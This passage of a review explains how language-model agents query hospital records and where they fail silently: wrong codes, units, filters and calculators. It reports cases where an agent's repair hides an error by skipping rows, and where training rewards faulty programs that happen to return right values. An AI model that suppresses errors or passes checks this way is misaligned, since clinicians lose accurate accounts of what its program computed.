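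The third question was how many times a doctor had prescribed famotidine, which reduces stomach acid, during the patient's last hospital visit. This time the agent fetched the right types of resource, including 77 MedicationRequests. FHIR lets a hospital either write the drug's name in the prescription or link to a separate Medication resource that contains it. This hospital uses links, but the program read only the field for a written name, so the program returned 0 when the answer was 1.

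Searching by name instead of code can fail too. Another agent counted haemoglobin tests by matching the name and got three instead of two, because the word also appeared in a result with a different code.

These errors are all silent, because a program that runs on the wrong data returns a number that looks as certain as a correct one. A zero is especially hard to interpret, because a failed search and a true absence produce the same output. *ASCENT* (Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that Bayer uses to analyse patient data, lists implausible zeros among the signs that a query used the wrong table, codes or unit.

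A failed search can also hide a second mistake. FHIR marks a completed visit with the status "finished", so an agent that searches for "completed" finds nothing. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used 225 synthetic patients to compare 3,600 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the prompt explained this status. The agent had to find a completed visit and decide whether the linked records supported a claim, such as that the patient had received a vaccine. To succeed, it needed the right answer, the right supporting records and a complete search. With the explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.3%.

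But the agent got worse at recognising when the record contained too little evidence to decide. In the 900 pairs of this kind, the share of correct "insufficient evidence" answers fell from 49.2% to 29.3%, even though the agent now found the right visit in all 900 instead of 661. Of the 226 answers that changed from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where it had previously missed the visit. Many of the earlier answers had apparently been right because the agent saw nothing to misread. An empty result is therefore a good reason to decline to answer only if the search was sound.

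The explanation raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate from 35.9% to 80.4% in a separate test with 48 patients, but made no clear difference for Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even a correct request can return the wrong data. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) deliberately made tools fail, for example by returning outdated results, part of a patient's history or another patient's data. They tested nine setups with small open models on tasks that each setup could solve when the tools worked. With the faults, the setups failed in 32% to 68% of runs. Adding a layer of software between the agent and its tools raised success by 14 to 47 percentage points. Its functions included checking that results belonged to the right patient and fetching the remaining pages when a server split a long result.

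### Newer models and training

Two studies from May 2026 tested newer models on *FHIR-AgentBench*. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 424 of its questions. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) used a different selection and marking method, so the two sets of scores are only roughly comparable.

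| Study | Model | Correct answers | After adapting it to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knorr and colleagues | o4-mini | 46.9% | not tested |
| Knorr and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | not tested |
| Knorr and colleagues | GLM-5 | 58.7% | not tested |
| Knorr and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 19.7% | 76.7% |
| Moll and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 51.5% | 58.2% |

The newer models were only slightly better than o4-mini, but training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on questions like the benchmark's made it much better than any of them. Knorr and colleagues had Qwen3-8B attempt each training question eight times. A second model graded the attempts, and the training made the steps in the successful ones more likely. The trained model also needed fewer steps per answer. It had learned how this server stores its data, which a general model has to work out again for each question. It was still unreliable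 at following links from prescriptions to drug names. Knorr and colleagues did not test it on another hospital's server, where some of what it had learned might be wrong.

Moll and colleagues left the model unchanged and gave it written instructions based on its failures. They kept a new instruction only if it corrected more wrong answers to test questions than it introduced, and did not increase the number of previously correct answers that became wrong. Instructions learned on three other benchmarks lowered the score to between 46% and 48%, mainly because they were written for a different way of calling the tools.

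Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the best score current models can reach on this benchmark is unknown. The 57-point gain from training suggests that much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how one particular database works. The remaining methods give an agent that knowledge without training it.

### Mapping a phrase to the codes in use

The easiest remedy is to look at the data before writing the query. Knorr and colleagues' prompt told the agent, "If unsure about a resource's schema, print a sample first." Printing one MedicationRequest would have shown the famotidine agent that the drug's name was in a linked resource.

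Concept mapping is a more systematic method. It translates a clinical phrase, such as "type 2 diabetes", into the codes under which a database stores the matching data. EHRMaster's step of matching a plan's terms to column names is a simple version of it. The Bayer system that Ziletti and colleagues describe does it in several steps:

1. A search program finds the codes whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the phrase.
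2. A language model removes those that do not fit clinically.
3. The system adds related codes, such as narrower forms of a disease or other drugs in the same class.
4. It counts how many patients in the database have each code.
5. It rewrites the codes in the database's own format. Some databases drop the dot from ICD codes, for example, so that E11.9 becomes E119.

The fourth step addresses the respiratory rate error. A standard code can be correct but match no patients because the hospital uses a different one. The system also gives the model sample values from each column and a summary of how they are distributed, which can reveal mixed units or unexpected spellings.

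In MIMIC-IV, an agent could run a query like this before it looks up anybody's creatinine:

```
SELECT d.itemid, d.label, l.valueuom,
       COUNT(DISTINCT l.subject_id) AS patients,
       MIN(l.valuenum) AS lowest,
       MAX(l.valuenum) AS highest
FROM labevents l
JOIN d_labitems d ON d.itemid = l.itemid
WHERE LOWER(d.label) LIKE '%creatinine%'
GROUP BY d.itemid, d.label, l.valueuom
ORDER BY d.itemid, patients DESC;
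```

It lists every test with "creatinine" in its name, along with the unit, the number of patients and the range of values. In an invented hospital with mixed units, the output might look like this:

| Code | Name | Unit | Patients | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 777 | Creatinine | mg/dL | 9,120 | 0.2 | 14.8 |
| 777 | Creatinine | µmol/L | 640 | 27 | 1,105 |
| 778 | Creatinine, urine | mg/dL | 1,310 | 8 | 412 |

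These three rows show that the blood test has one code but two units, and that the agent must leave out the urine test. The same search of names across every resource type would have found the ostomy measurements among the Observations.

OMOP databases make the mapping easier because they include a shared vocabulary. In *FastOMOP* (2026), one agent looks up a phrase in the vocabulary tables and finds its concept numbers before a second agent writes the SQL. People can also prepare the lists of codes in advance. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) uses a library of concepts from the National Health Service in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, in England. Its entry for type 2 diabetes combines more than 160 codes. The model only has to choose the right concept, but somebody has to maintain the library, and it doesn't cover concepts that nobody has added. Automatic lists, however, can diverge from what the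 user meant.

### Building a semantic layer by running queries

A semantic layer describes what the contents of a database mean, such as which column contains the dose or what unit a test uses. Hospitals rarely write all of this down. In *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) present GATE, a method in which an agent works out the missing parts by running queries.

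An ordinary agent tends to write its first guess into a query and change it only if the result looks wrong. GATE keeps several guesses open until the data support one of them. Applied to the invented creatinine record, it would work as follows:

1. The model divides the final query into named parts and marks those it cannot write yet. It can already select the creatinine rows, but it does not know how to put every value into mg/dL.
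2. It writes down competing guesses and what the data would look like under each. If every value is in mg/dL, they should all be of similar size. If some are in µmol/L, there should be a second group that is far larger.
3. It runs a query on the part that is ready, which returns values such as 1.0, 1.1 and 124.
4. It compares the result with the guesses, keeps the one that fits and writes the SQL, which in this case converts each value according to its unit column.
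5. It saves the query, the result and the new SQL as a memory entry, so that other attempts at the same question can use them.

If the result fits none of the guesses, the model runs another query or changes the plan. It also keeps a summary of what earlier queries have ruled out.

Lee, Kim and Hwang tested GATE on RealEHR, 47 questions that medical professionals wrote about a hospital's data. The database has 29 tables with an average of 38 columns, and its names and values mix Korean and English. A single drug can appear under a trade name, a generic name, a Korean translation, a hospital code or an abbreviation.

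One question is which drugs could have lengthened a patient's QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing. The agent has to find which column contains the term "QTc", get the date of the abnormal result and list the six drugs the patient was taking then. It then has to identify the two that can lengthen the interval, azithromycin and clofazimine. The database has no column for that, so this step depends on the model's medical knowledge.

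With GPT-5.4-mini, GATE compared with other methods as follows. ReAct is the usual agent loop, and ReFoRCE adds steps in which the agent explores columns and corrects itself.

| Method | Correct answers | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.9% | 6.3 |
| ReFoRCE | 48.6% | not reported |
| Six ReAct runs, with a model choosing the best answer | 51.1% | 39.1 |
| GATE | 55.2% | 36.0 |

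GATE scored 12 points higher than a single ReAct run but made almost six times as many model calls. Six ReAct runs made slightly more calls than GATE and came within about 4 points of it. On 47 questions, 4 points is about two questions, so this is weak evidence that GATE is better than running ReAct several times. On 100 questions about MIMIC data, GATE led ReAct by only about 2 points. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B, GATE answered 5.6% of the RealEHR questions correctly, compared with 1.7% for ReAct.

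The researchers also removed parts of GATE to see which ones mattered. Without the step that judges how far each plan has progressed and what is blocking it, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 44.7%, and without the summaries of earlier results it fell to 46.8%. Preventing the agent from reusing memory entries lowered accuracy by only 2 points. The published procedure starts every question with an empty memory, so the test does not show whether a hospital could build a lasting semantic layer that makes later questions easier to answer.

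GATE created 912 entries, and a manual check found errors in the summaries of only five. Yet almost half of the final answers were wrong. An entry can accurately describe data that are the wrong data for the question.

In one case, two accurate entries led to different answers. The question was which drugs a patient received when eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, were at their highest. The hospital records eosinophils both as a percentage, which peaked at 29% on 28 January 2024, and as an absolute count, which peaked at 3,029 on 18 November 2023. Each date gives a different list of drugs, and no further query can determine which measurement the doctor had in mind.

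## Writing and running the program, or calling a validated calculator

Once an agent has found the right tables and codes, it has to turn the question into something a computer can run. It can write its own program, combine ready-made definitions in a simpler query language, or call a calculator that people have already tested. Each option leaves the model less to write and fewer chances to make a mistake than the one before it, but can also answer fewer questions.

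### The loop of writing, running and repairing

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EHRAgent*, set out a loop that later systems still use in some form. In outline, it works like this:

```
notes    = model(schema, question)
examples = the 4 solved questions most similar to this one
program  = model(schema, tools, examples, question, notes)
repeat up to 10 times:
    output = run(program)
    if the model signals that it has finished: answer and stop
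    cause   = model(question, program, output)
    program = model(program, output, cause)
```

The model first reads a description of the database and writes notes on where the relevant data are. For a question about aspirin, it might note that drug names are in the prescriptions table. The software then searches a memory of solved questions for the four with the closest wording and adds their programs to the prompt as examples. It measures closeness by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one question into the other. This works because similar wording often, but not always, calls for a similar program. "Highest creatinine" and "lowest creatinine" are only four changes apart but refer to opposite ends of the range.

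The model then writes a plan as a Python program. It can use ready-made functions that load a table, filter rows, calculate a date or run SQL. For example, to find the length of a patient's last hospital stay, EHRAgent fetched the admission and discharge times with SQL and subtracted them in Python.

If the program fails, the software sends the model the type, text and location of the error and asks for the most likely cause. The researchers call this "rubber duck" debugging, after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck to find the mistake. They added the step because models tended to make small edits in response to an error message without working out what had gone wrong. The loop ends after ten steps or when the model signals that it has finished, which it can do even if its answer is wrong.

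Shi and colleagues tested EHRAgent with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on three sets of questions. Hospital staff contributed the questions in the sets for eICU and MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The questions in the third set, TREQS, are templates filled with values from MIMIC-III.

| Dataset | Questions | Best of nine other methods, correct | EHRAgent, correct | EHRAgent, program ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
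| MIMIC-III | 580 | 39.1% | 59.0% | 85.9% |
| eICU | 580 | 40.7% | 53.1% | 91.7% |
| TREQS | 996 | 40.1% | 69.7% | 88.0% |

EHRAgent's lead ranged from 12.4 points on eICU to 29.6 on TREQS. But about four in ten of its programs that ran on eICU gave a wrong answer. With the weaker GPT-3.5, 79% of the MIMIC-III programs ran, but only 34% gave the right answer.

The researchers attribute most of EHRAgent's errors on MIMIC-III to the model's failure to find the cause of a problem within ten steps. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. The agent failed on 41% of the questions, and in about two thirds of those failures its program ran.

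The test also left out every question whose correct answer was empty, so it does not show how often EHRAgent takes a failed search to mean that the records contain no matching data.

### Which parts of the loop mattered

To measure what each part contributed, Shi and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results on MIMIC-III:

| Part removed | Correct | Program or plan ran |
|---|---|---|
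| None | 59.0% | 85.9% |
| Memory of solved questions | 51.7% | 83.4% |
| Explanation of the error's cause | 42.9% | 77.2% |
| Notes on where the data are | 33.7% | 69.2% |
| Code (the model plans in plain language and calls tools) | 24.6% | 62.1% |

Code mattered most on MIMIC-III, where replacing it with plain-language plans lowered the score by 34 points. On eICU, the same change lowered the score by only 9 points, while removing the notes lowered it by 23. One possible reason is that the eICU questions need fewer tables, 1.7 on average compared with 2.5 for MIMIC-III, so a program has less to coordinate. The notes made a large difference on both datasets, which fits the evidence from *FHIR-AgentBench* that much of the difficulty is knowing how a particular database stores its data.

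EHRAgent's result for memory depends on having an answer key, which hospitals rarely have. The researchers used the key to save only the programs that gave correct answers. In a second test, the agent saved every program that ran. The share of programs that ran rose to 90.1%, but the share of correct answers fell to 53.2%, barely better than with no memory. Some of the saved programs were wrong, and the agent used them as examples for new ones. A hospital that builds such a memory would therefore need someone to check the programs before saving them.

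### What an error message can correct

An error message helps when the computer cannot carry out an instruction, but a program that runs and does the wrong thing produces no message. The table below lists mistakes that a model could make with MIMIC-IV data. Two of them, filtering by patient instead of by stay and using the real date, are based on errors that Shi and colleagues found in EHRAgent's programs.

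| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leaves out a closing bracket | Syntax error, with the line number |
| Asks for the column "value_num" when its name is "valuenum" | Error: no such column |
| Subtracts 1.0 from the text "124" | Type error |
| Takes the maximum of the texts "9.8" and "14.2" | Returns 9.8, because text sorts character by character |
| Uses the code for urine creatinine | Returns urine results |
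| Adds up the cost of one hospital stay but filters by patient number | Returns the cost of all the patient's stays |
| Selects results since yesterday, using the computer's clock | Returns the patient's whole history, because MIMIC-IV's dates are after 2100 |

The first three mistakes stop the program, and the model can usually correct them from the error message. The last four produce wrong results without an error message. The third and fourth both treat a number stored as text as if it were a number, but only subtraction raises an error.

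A repair can also turn a visible error into a silent one. The kidney-injury program in the second section converts creatinine values with a list that contains the units "mg/dL" and "umol/L". Suppose the laboratory writes the second unit as "µmol/L", with the Greek letter. The program stops with this message:

```
KeyError: 'µmol/L'
```

The model could add the missing spelling to the list, and the program would then find the rise of 0.40 mg/dL. Skipping rows with an unknown unit would also remove the error, but the program would then ignore the result of 124 µmol/L and find no kidney injury. The error message shows where the program stopped, but the model still has to choose a repair that preserves the meaning of the question. A reviewer should therefore check what changed between the first version and the one that ran.

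### What later systems kept

Later systems kept the cycle of running a program and reading the result. *Generating Querying Code from Text for Multi-Modal Electronic Health Record* (2025) also gives the model column descriptions and similar solved questions. Its repair step sends errors, such as wrong file paths and mismatched columns, back to the model until the query works or the attempts run out. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) cites successors that add training, requests for clarification and questions about long patient histories. In *EHR-Complex*, agents run SQL or Python in a sandbox isolated from other systems. The 12 agents tested still had trouble with medical codes and SQL logic, and mistakes in either often produce no error message.

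In *MedAgentGym*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used the loop to train models. They assembled 72,413 tasks from 12 biomedical datasets. The tasks, each with a known answer, include database questions, medical calculations and statistical programming. An agent has up to 15 turns and 120 seconds for each task. A second model rewrites error messages in plain language.

The researchers first trained small models to imitate 2,137 successful runs by GPT-4.1-mini. They then showed the models pairs of programs, one that had succeeded and one that had failed, and trained them to prefer the first. This raised scores greatly on test questions from the eight datasets used in training, but not on four others:

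| Model | Average on the eight training datasets | Average on four other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 59.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 66.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 70.2 | 51.1 |

One of the four other datasets, EHR-SeqSQL, appears to use the same MIMIC-III tables as the training questions. The smaller model improved by only about one point on EHR-SeqSQL, but from 13% to 64% on the original MIMIC-III questions. Familiarity with the database was apparently not enough for a large gain, and part of the improvement on the original questions may have come from learning the form of the training tasks. Knorr and colleagues' large gain on *FHIR-AgentBench* might also carry over poorly to other tasks.

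Xu and colleagues judge a program by its output, because different programs can correctly answer the same question. Training can therefore reward a faulty program that happens to return the right value. For instance, a program that reads only results in mg/dL gives the right answer for every patient who has no results in other units.

In successful runs on the MIMIC-III database questions, agents mostly looked at the data first. About 71% of their actions requested information about the data, 29% ran code and fewer than 0.1% were debugging. Debugging made up 25% of the actions in the medical calculation tasks, and removing the debugging step lowered scores in every category of task.

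Agents can also get stuck. About half of GPT-4.1's errors in *MedAgentGym* were loops in which it repeated the same action until its turns ran out. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on realistic doctors' tasks, ends a run under any of three conditions:

- the same tool returns the same error five times in a row;
- the agent makes the same call and gets the same output five times in a row;
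- the agent repeats the same group of calls five times within ten steps.

These rules save time and money by stopping endless loops and reporting them as failures, but they don't detect an agent that is progressing steadily towards a wrong answer.

### A simpler language built on prepared concepts

Instead of letting the model write any program, developers can restrict it to combining definitions that people have already prepared. *ClinQueryAgent* does this with the 16,452 concepts in its NHS library. A user might ask for patients with type 2 diabetes who take Ozempic, a brand of semaglutide. The agent finds the two concepts and writes a line of logic such as this:

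```
Diabetes type II AND Semaglutide - last 3 months
```

The software converts the line into SQL and runs it. A clinician who can't read SQL can still see which concepts the agent chose and how it combined them. The agent never sees patient data, so the hospital can use a commercial cloud model without sending it any records.

With this protection, the agent does not receive the result of its query, so the user has to notice suspicious zeros and look at sample values, two of the methods described in the previous section. The concepts also limit which questions the agent can answer. Time periods are available only where somebody has built them into a concept, as in "last 3 months", so the agent could not search for a creatinine rise within 48 hours unless the library already contained a concept for it.

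Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 staff from 15 healthcare practices with 148,319 patients used the system in 354 chats. They opened the results in 65% of the chats. They rated only 47 replies, 29 of them as useful. Several complaints were about requests the system was not built for, such as adding a user account.

The developers also wrote reference queries for 82 real requests and compared the patients these selected with the patients the system's queries selected. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. The system scored 0.68 when each request had its own chat. The score fell to 0.12 when one agent answered all the requests in a single long chat and searched the concepts itself, because search results filled up its input. Giving the searches to a second agent, which returned only a short list, raised the score to 0.73,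 and adding an outside medical vocabulary raised it to 0.75.

The vocabulary helped much more with brand names. On 100 questions asking for patients who take a particular branded medicine, it raised F1 from 0.51 to 0.85 by linking each brand to its active ingredient, the name the library uses.

In a typical failure, the agent chose the wrong concept. When a pharmacist asked how many patients were taking PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy), the agent counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug. The logic was valid and the SQL ran. Anyone who read the concept's name could have caught the mistake, but the study did not measure how often users noticed such errors before relying on the result.

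### Calling a validated calculator

A validated calculator is a fixed, tested program for one clinical formula or score. The model chooses the calculator and supplies the inputs, but does not write the formula. The function below uses the 2021 CKD-EPI formula to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood.

```
def egfr_ckd_epi_2021(creatinine_mg_dl, age, female):
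    if not 0.1 <= creatinine_mg_dl <= 30:
        raise ValueError("Check the creatinine unit")
    k, a = (0.7, -0.241) if female else (0.9, -0.302)
    ratio = creatinine_mg_dl / k
    egfr = 142 * min(ratio, 1)**a * max(ratio, 1)**-1.2 * 0.9938**age
    return egfr * 1.012 if female else egfr
```

The function also checks its input and stops if a model passes it the invented patient's creatinine of 124 µmol/L without converting it to mg/dL. Without this check, the formula would return an eGFR of 0.3 for a man of 60, which would mean almost no kidney function. The correct input of 1.40 mg/dL gives 58.

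The strongest evidence for this approach comes from a study by Goodell and colleagues. According to the research team's post, *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?*, the study covered 48 calculations, from liver transplant scores to stroke risk. Existing online calculators are designed for people to fill in by hand, so the team built OpenMedCalc, a set of calculators that a model can call directly.

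Ahn (2026, *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*) reports that these calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents using Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents using GPT models. They also did better than document lookup or a general code interpreter.

*MedCalc-Bench*, a test of calculations based on patient notes, identifies three common errors: taking the wrong values from the note, using the wrong equation and doing the arithmetic incorrectly. A code interpreter addresses only the arithmetic errors, because the model still has to supply the equation. A validated calculator also addresses equation errors, once the model has chosen the right calculator.

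This is consistent with scores from other studies collected in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026). GPT-4 answered 50.9% of questions correctly when it reasoned in text after seeing one worked example, and 48.5% when it wrote code without an example. The prompts differed, so the comparison isn't clean, but writing code clearly did not solve the problem.

The gain from calculators is less clear for newer models. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 scored 86% on *MedCalc-Bench* questions as an agent with code, but the collected scores include only 61.3% for Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, with Python and a long reasoning budget. Such a large gap in favor of the older model suggests that the test set-ups are not comparable. A direct comparison of calculators and open code on current models would be more informative than either score.

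*AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn risk scores described in medical abstracts in the PubMed database into 2,164 Python calculators, many for scores that had no online version. Human reviewers checked 100 of the calculators and found the calculation logic correct in 87.6% and the explanation of the result correct in 89.0%. Results matched a manual calculation in 91.6% of 500 tests, but in only 84.0% of 100 tests that included harder cases close to a decision threshold.

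About one in eight of these calculators therefore had faulty logic. A mistake in a shared calculator, unlike one in a program written for a single question, affects every patient the calculator is used for, so someone should check each calculator against the full original paper before adding it to a hospital's library. *CodeClinic* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a model turns clinical guidelines into a library of Python functions that are then clinically verified.

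Even with these flaws, the calculators helped considerably on RiskQA, a set of 350 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 answered 87.7% correctly with them and 40.9% when it reasoned without them. GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% with the calculators, higher than GPT-4 without them.

### Choosing the right calculator and inputs

Even a correct formula gives a misleading answer if it is the wrong one for the patient. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose the intended calculator for 82.3% of the RiskQA questions and GPT-3.5 for 66.3%. GPT-4 answered correctly more often than it chose the intended calculator, probably because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck or with a similar calculator.

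Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this choice separately in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*. They wrote 1,009 multiple-choice questions about 35 calculators and tested nine models. On a subset of 100 questions, two people averaged 79.5% (confidence interval 73.5% to 85.0%), and the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 66.0% (56.7% to 75.3%). The intervals overlap slightly, so the people's lead is likely but not certain. Among the best models' errors, 49.3% were failures to understand the case and only 7.1% came from not knowing the calculators, so better descriptions of the calculators would have fixed few of them.

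o1 is an old model by now, but the problem did not disappear with its successors. *MedMCP-Calc* tested 23 models on 118 tasks in which the agent had to choose a calculator and get the inputs from a record database. The requests were deliberately vague, as real ones often are, and even GPT-5 had difficulty choosing.

Sometimes the choice is between versions of the same formula. The invented patient had a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL at a clinic five months before admission. If he is a man of 60, the 2021 version of CKD-EPI gives an eGFR of 63. The 2009 version gives 59, or 69 if the record describes him as Black, because that version included an adjustment for race. Doctors use 60 as a threshold when they diagnose chronic kidney disease, so the choice of version can change which side of the threshold he falls on. Naming the tool "egfr_ckd_epi_2021" instead of "eGFR" makes the version clear.

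The formula can also be wrong for the patient's current condition. CKD-EPI assumes stable creatinine, but this patient's rose from 1.0 to 1.4 within 36 hours in hospital. His eGFR of 58 on day 3 was therefore calculated correctly but was a poor estimate of his kidney function that evening.

Missing inputs are another problem. Jin and colleagues applied 16 common calculators to 698 emergency department notes from Yale Medicine. For each calculator, doctors reviewed the five patients the system ranked at highest risk. They judged 80.6% of these patients eligible for the calculator and 10.6% ineligible. Among patients who were at least partly eligible, the calculation was fully correct in 52.3% of cases and partly correct in another 28.5%.

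Two calculators did especially badly because the model made wrong assumptions about missing values. One was the HEART score for chest pain, which needs a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. If the note doesn't mention troponin, a model may treat it as normal and give the patient zero points for it. The calculator then returns a score with no sign that one input was a guess. A safer calculator would stop when an input is missing, as the function above does when a unit looks wrong. The review may overstate how often such errors occur, because errors that inflate a patient's risk also make that patient more likely to appear in the top five.

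Some calculators need the output of others. *MeNTi* (2025) lets one tool call another to fill in an input or convert a unit. The model then doesn't have to copy intermediate values, but an error in one tool's output carries over to the tool that uses it.

An agent can choose the wrong tool and still give the right answer. *CardioAgent* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini 13 fixed tools for heart patients, including risk scores and a check for drug interactions. In nine synthetic cases, the model's score rose from 66.7% with specialised instructions alone to 100% with the tools, patient records and guideline search. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as 70%. In one case, about taking warfarin with ibuprofen, the agent called a general tool for checking recommendations instead of the one for drug interactions. It still gave the right warning, but the log contained no interaction check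 to support it.

The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Open SQL or Python | Prepared concepts | Validated calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Almost any question the data can answer | Questions that combine existing concepts | Formulas and scores in the library |
| What a reviewer has to check | The whole program | The concepts and how they combine | The calculator, its version and the inputs |
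| Typical failure | The program runs but uses the wrong column, code or filter | The agent chooses the wrong concept, or none exists | The agent chooses the wrong calculator or guesses an input |

An agent can combine these methods to answer one question. To estimate a patient's kidney function, it could fetch the latest creatinine with SQL and pass it to the eGFR calculator. It makes sense to use a calculator wherever one exists and write new code only for the rest, so that a reviewer has less to read. But the calculator does not protect against mistakes in the SQL. If the query fetches another patient's creatinine, the calculator will still return a precise eGFR, based on the wrong person's data.

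### Running a program so that others can repeat it

In a hospital, new results arrive all the time and software changes, so developers have to take steps to make a program's output repeatable.

The agent should have read-only access to the record. Otherwise, a program the model writes could change or delete rows it should only read. The database should enforce this limit through the permissions of the agent's account, because the model can fail to follow an instruction in the prompt. Xu and colleagues run each task in a separate container, a sealed environment with its own files and software, so that faulty code cannot damage the underlying data.

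The program should also run on a fixed snapshot of the data, with a stated time that counts as "now". If the laboratory corrects a creatinine result an hour later, rerunning the same program on the live record could give a different answer. A stated time also prevents the clock error that Shi and colleagues found, since "the last 24 hours" is then counted back from a time in the record.

Software versions should stay fixed too. For example, pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, changed how it reads columns with mixed date formats in version 2.0. Shi and colleagues report which versions of Python, the agent software and GPT-4 they used. The containers in *MedAgentGym* come with the necessary packages installed, but agents can install others during a run. That is convenient for research, but a hospital would have to record or forbid such additions. Code lists and calculators also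 need fixed versions, as the two versions of CKD-EPI show.

The system should save the exact program that produced the answer, because the model may write a different one next time. Ahn recommends logging every tool call with its inputs and sources. *CardioAgent* records the time, question, tool calls in order, answer and duration of each interaction. In one case, the log recorded that the agent had searched the guidelines up to six times without improving its answer, which helped explain why that case took 82 seconds when the others took 13 or less.

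For the kidney-injury program, a log entry could look like this:

```
question:  Did creatinine rise by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours?
data:      snapshot of 2130-03-04 00:00, read-only
now:       2130-03-04 00:00
software:  Python 3.12.4, no added packages
model:     name and version
program:   full text, including versions that failed
inputs:    0.9, 1.0, 1.1 mg/dL; 124 umol/L, with times
output:    2130-03-03 20:00:00: 1.40 mg/dL, up 0.40 in 36 h
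```

With this entry and the snapshot, another person can rerun the program without the model and should get the same line of output. If the output differs, the data, the software or the log must have changed. Keeping the failed versions also lets a reviewer see whether a repair, such as skipping rows with an unknown unit, changed which results the program counted.

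## Checking that the program answers the question asked

A saved program and a fixed snapshot let anyone repeat a result, even a wrong one, so somebody still has to check that the program computes what the user asked for. Error messages are becoming less useful for this check because the newest models seldom write code that a computer rejects. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026), which is not about medicine, found syntax errors in only 1.0% of GPT-6's queries and 2.6% of Claude 5's. But 17.7% of GPT-6's queries and 19.0% of Claude 5's left out a category that the question called for.

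### A filter that hides a kidney injury

The kidney-injury program in the second section would miss the injury if it kept only the results that are already in mg/dL. A model could write such a version like this:

```
kept = [(t, value) for t, value, unit in rows if unit == "mg/dL"]
rises = [b - a for s, a in kept for t, b in kept
         if timedelta(0) < t - s <= timedelta(hours=48)]
print(f"Largest rise within 48 h: {max(rises):.1f} mg/dL")
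print("Kidney injury:", "yes" if max(rises) >= 0.3 else "no")
```

For the invented patient, it prints:

```
Largest rise within 48 h: 0.2 mg/dL
Kidney injury: no
```

The filter drops the last result, 124 µmol/L, but the program raises no error because every instruction is valid. The filter also looks sensible because the criterion gives its threshold in mg/dL. Testing the program on a few patients whose results are all in mg/dL would not expose the mistake.

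### Types of silent error

The unit filter is one of several mistakes that make the program answer a different question without stopping it. The examples below about screening, glucose and gout come from Ziletti and colleagues, and the other two come from *EHR-Complex*.

| Type of error | The user asks for | The program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong population or denominator | The share of adult women screened for cervical cancer | Includes women who no longer have a cervix |
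| Wrong time window | The insurance of patients who were admitted again later | Counts only admissions within 30 days |
| Mixed units | Patients with blood glucose above 250 mg/dL | Compares 250 with values in other units too |
| Wrong counting unit | The diagnoses that the most patients have | Counts rows, so one patient can count many times |
| Existing cases taken for new ones | Adults who develop gout within a year | Includes people who already had gout |

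In the glucose example, a reading of 20 mmol/L equals about 360 mg/dL, but the program compares 20 with 250 and leaves the patient out. In the gout example, a diagnosis code in this year's data may be for a disease that began ten years ago. Epidemiologists therefore require a "washout", a period before the count starts when the patient was under observation and had no such diagnosis.

These errors can greatly change an answer. One question in *EHR-Complex* was how many patients had a certain diagnosis and blood test during their first hospital stay and a microbiology test during their second. The agent started from the first stay with that diagnosis and blood test, which could be a patient's fifth, and treated the next stay as the second. It reported 771 patients, but the correct number was 250.

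Another question was about patients with one particular asthma code who later had a hormone test and a prescription for acetaminophen. The agent included all asthma codes and every drug name containing "acetaminophen", and found 33 patients instead of 15. The reference answer also reflects a choice, since counting only the exact drug name excludes combination products that contain acetaminophen. A doctor might prefer the agent's reading of the drug but not of the diagnosis.

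Questions about groups of patients are especially prone to error, because one faulty rule applies to everyone in the group. Kimi-K2.5, one of the two best models in the main test, answered about 85% of questions about single patients correctly but only 40% of those about groups.

In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), 14 physicians in South Korea used GPT-5.4 to question a 100-patient sample of MIMIC-IV. Of 186 answers from the free-exploration part of the study, 134 were correct. About a third of the 52 wrong answers came from matching names too broadly or too narrowly. For example, a search for "epinephrine" also finds "norepinephrine", a different drug. Other programs counted hospital stays instead of patients, or reversed the meaning of a field that shows whether a nurse gave a drug. Some added conditions that nobody had requested,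 such as requiring a drug's order and its administration to have exactly the same time, which excluded most of the valid records.

About a quarter of the wrong answers carried over a mistake from earlier in the conversation. Once the agent had defined a group of patients incorrectly, it often reused that group for later questions without checking it.

### EPITRAP

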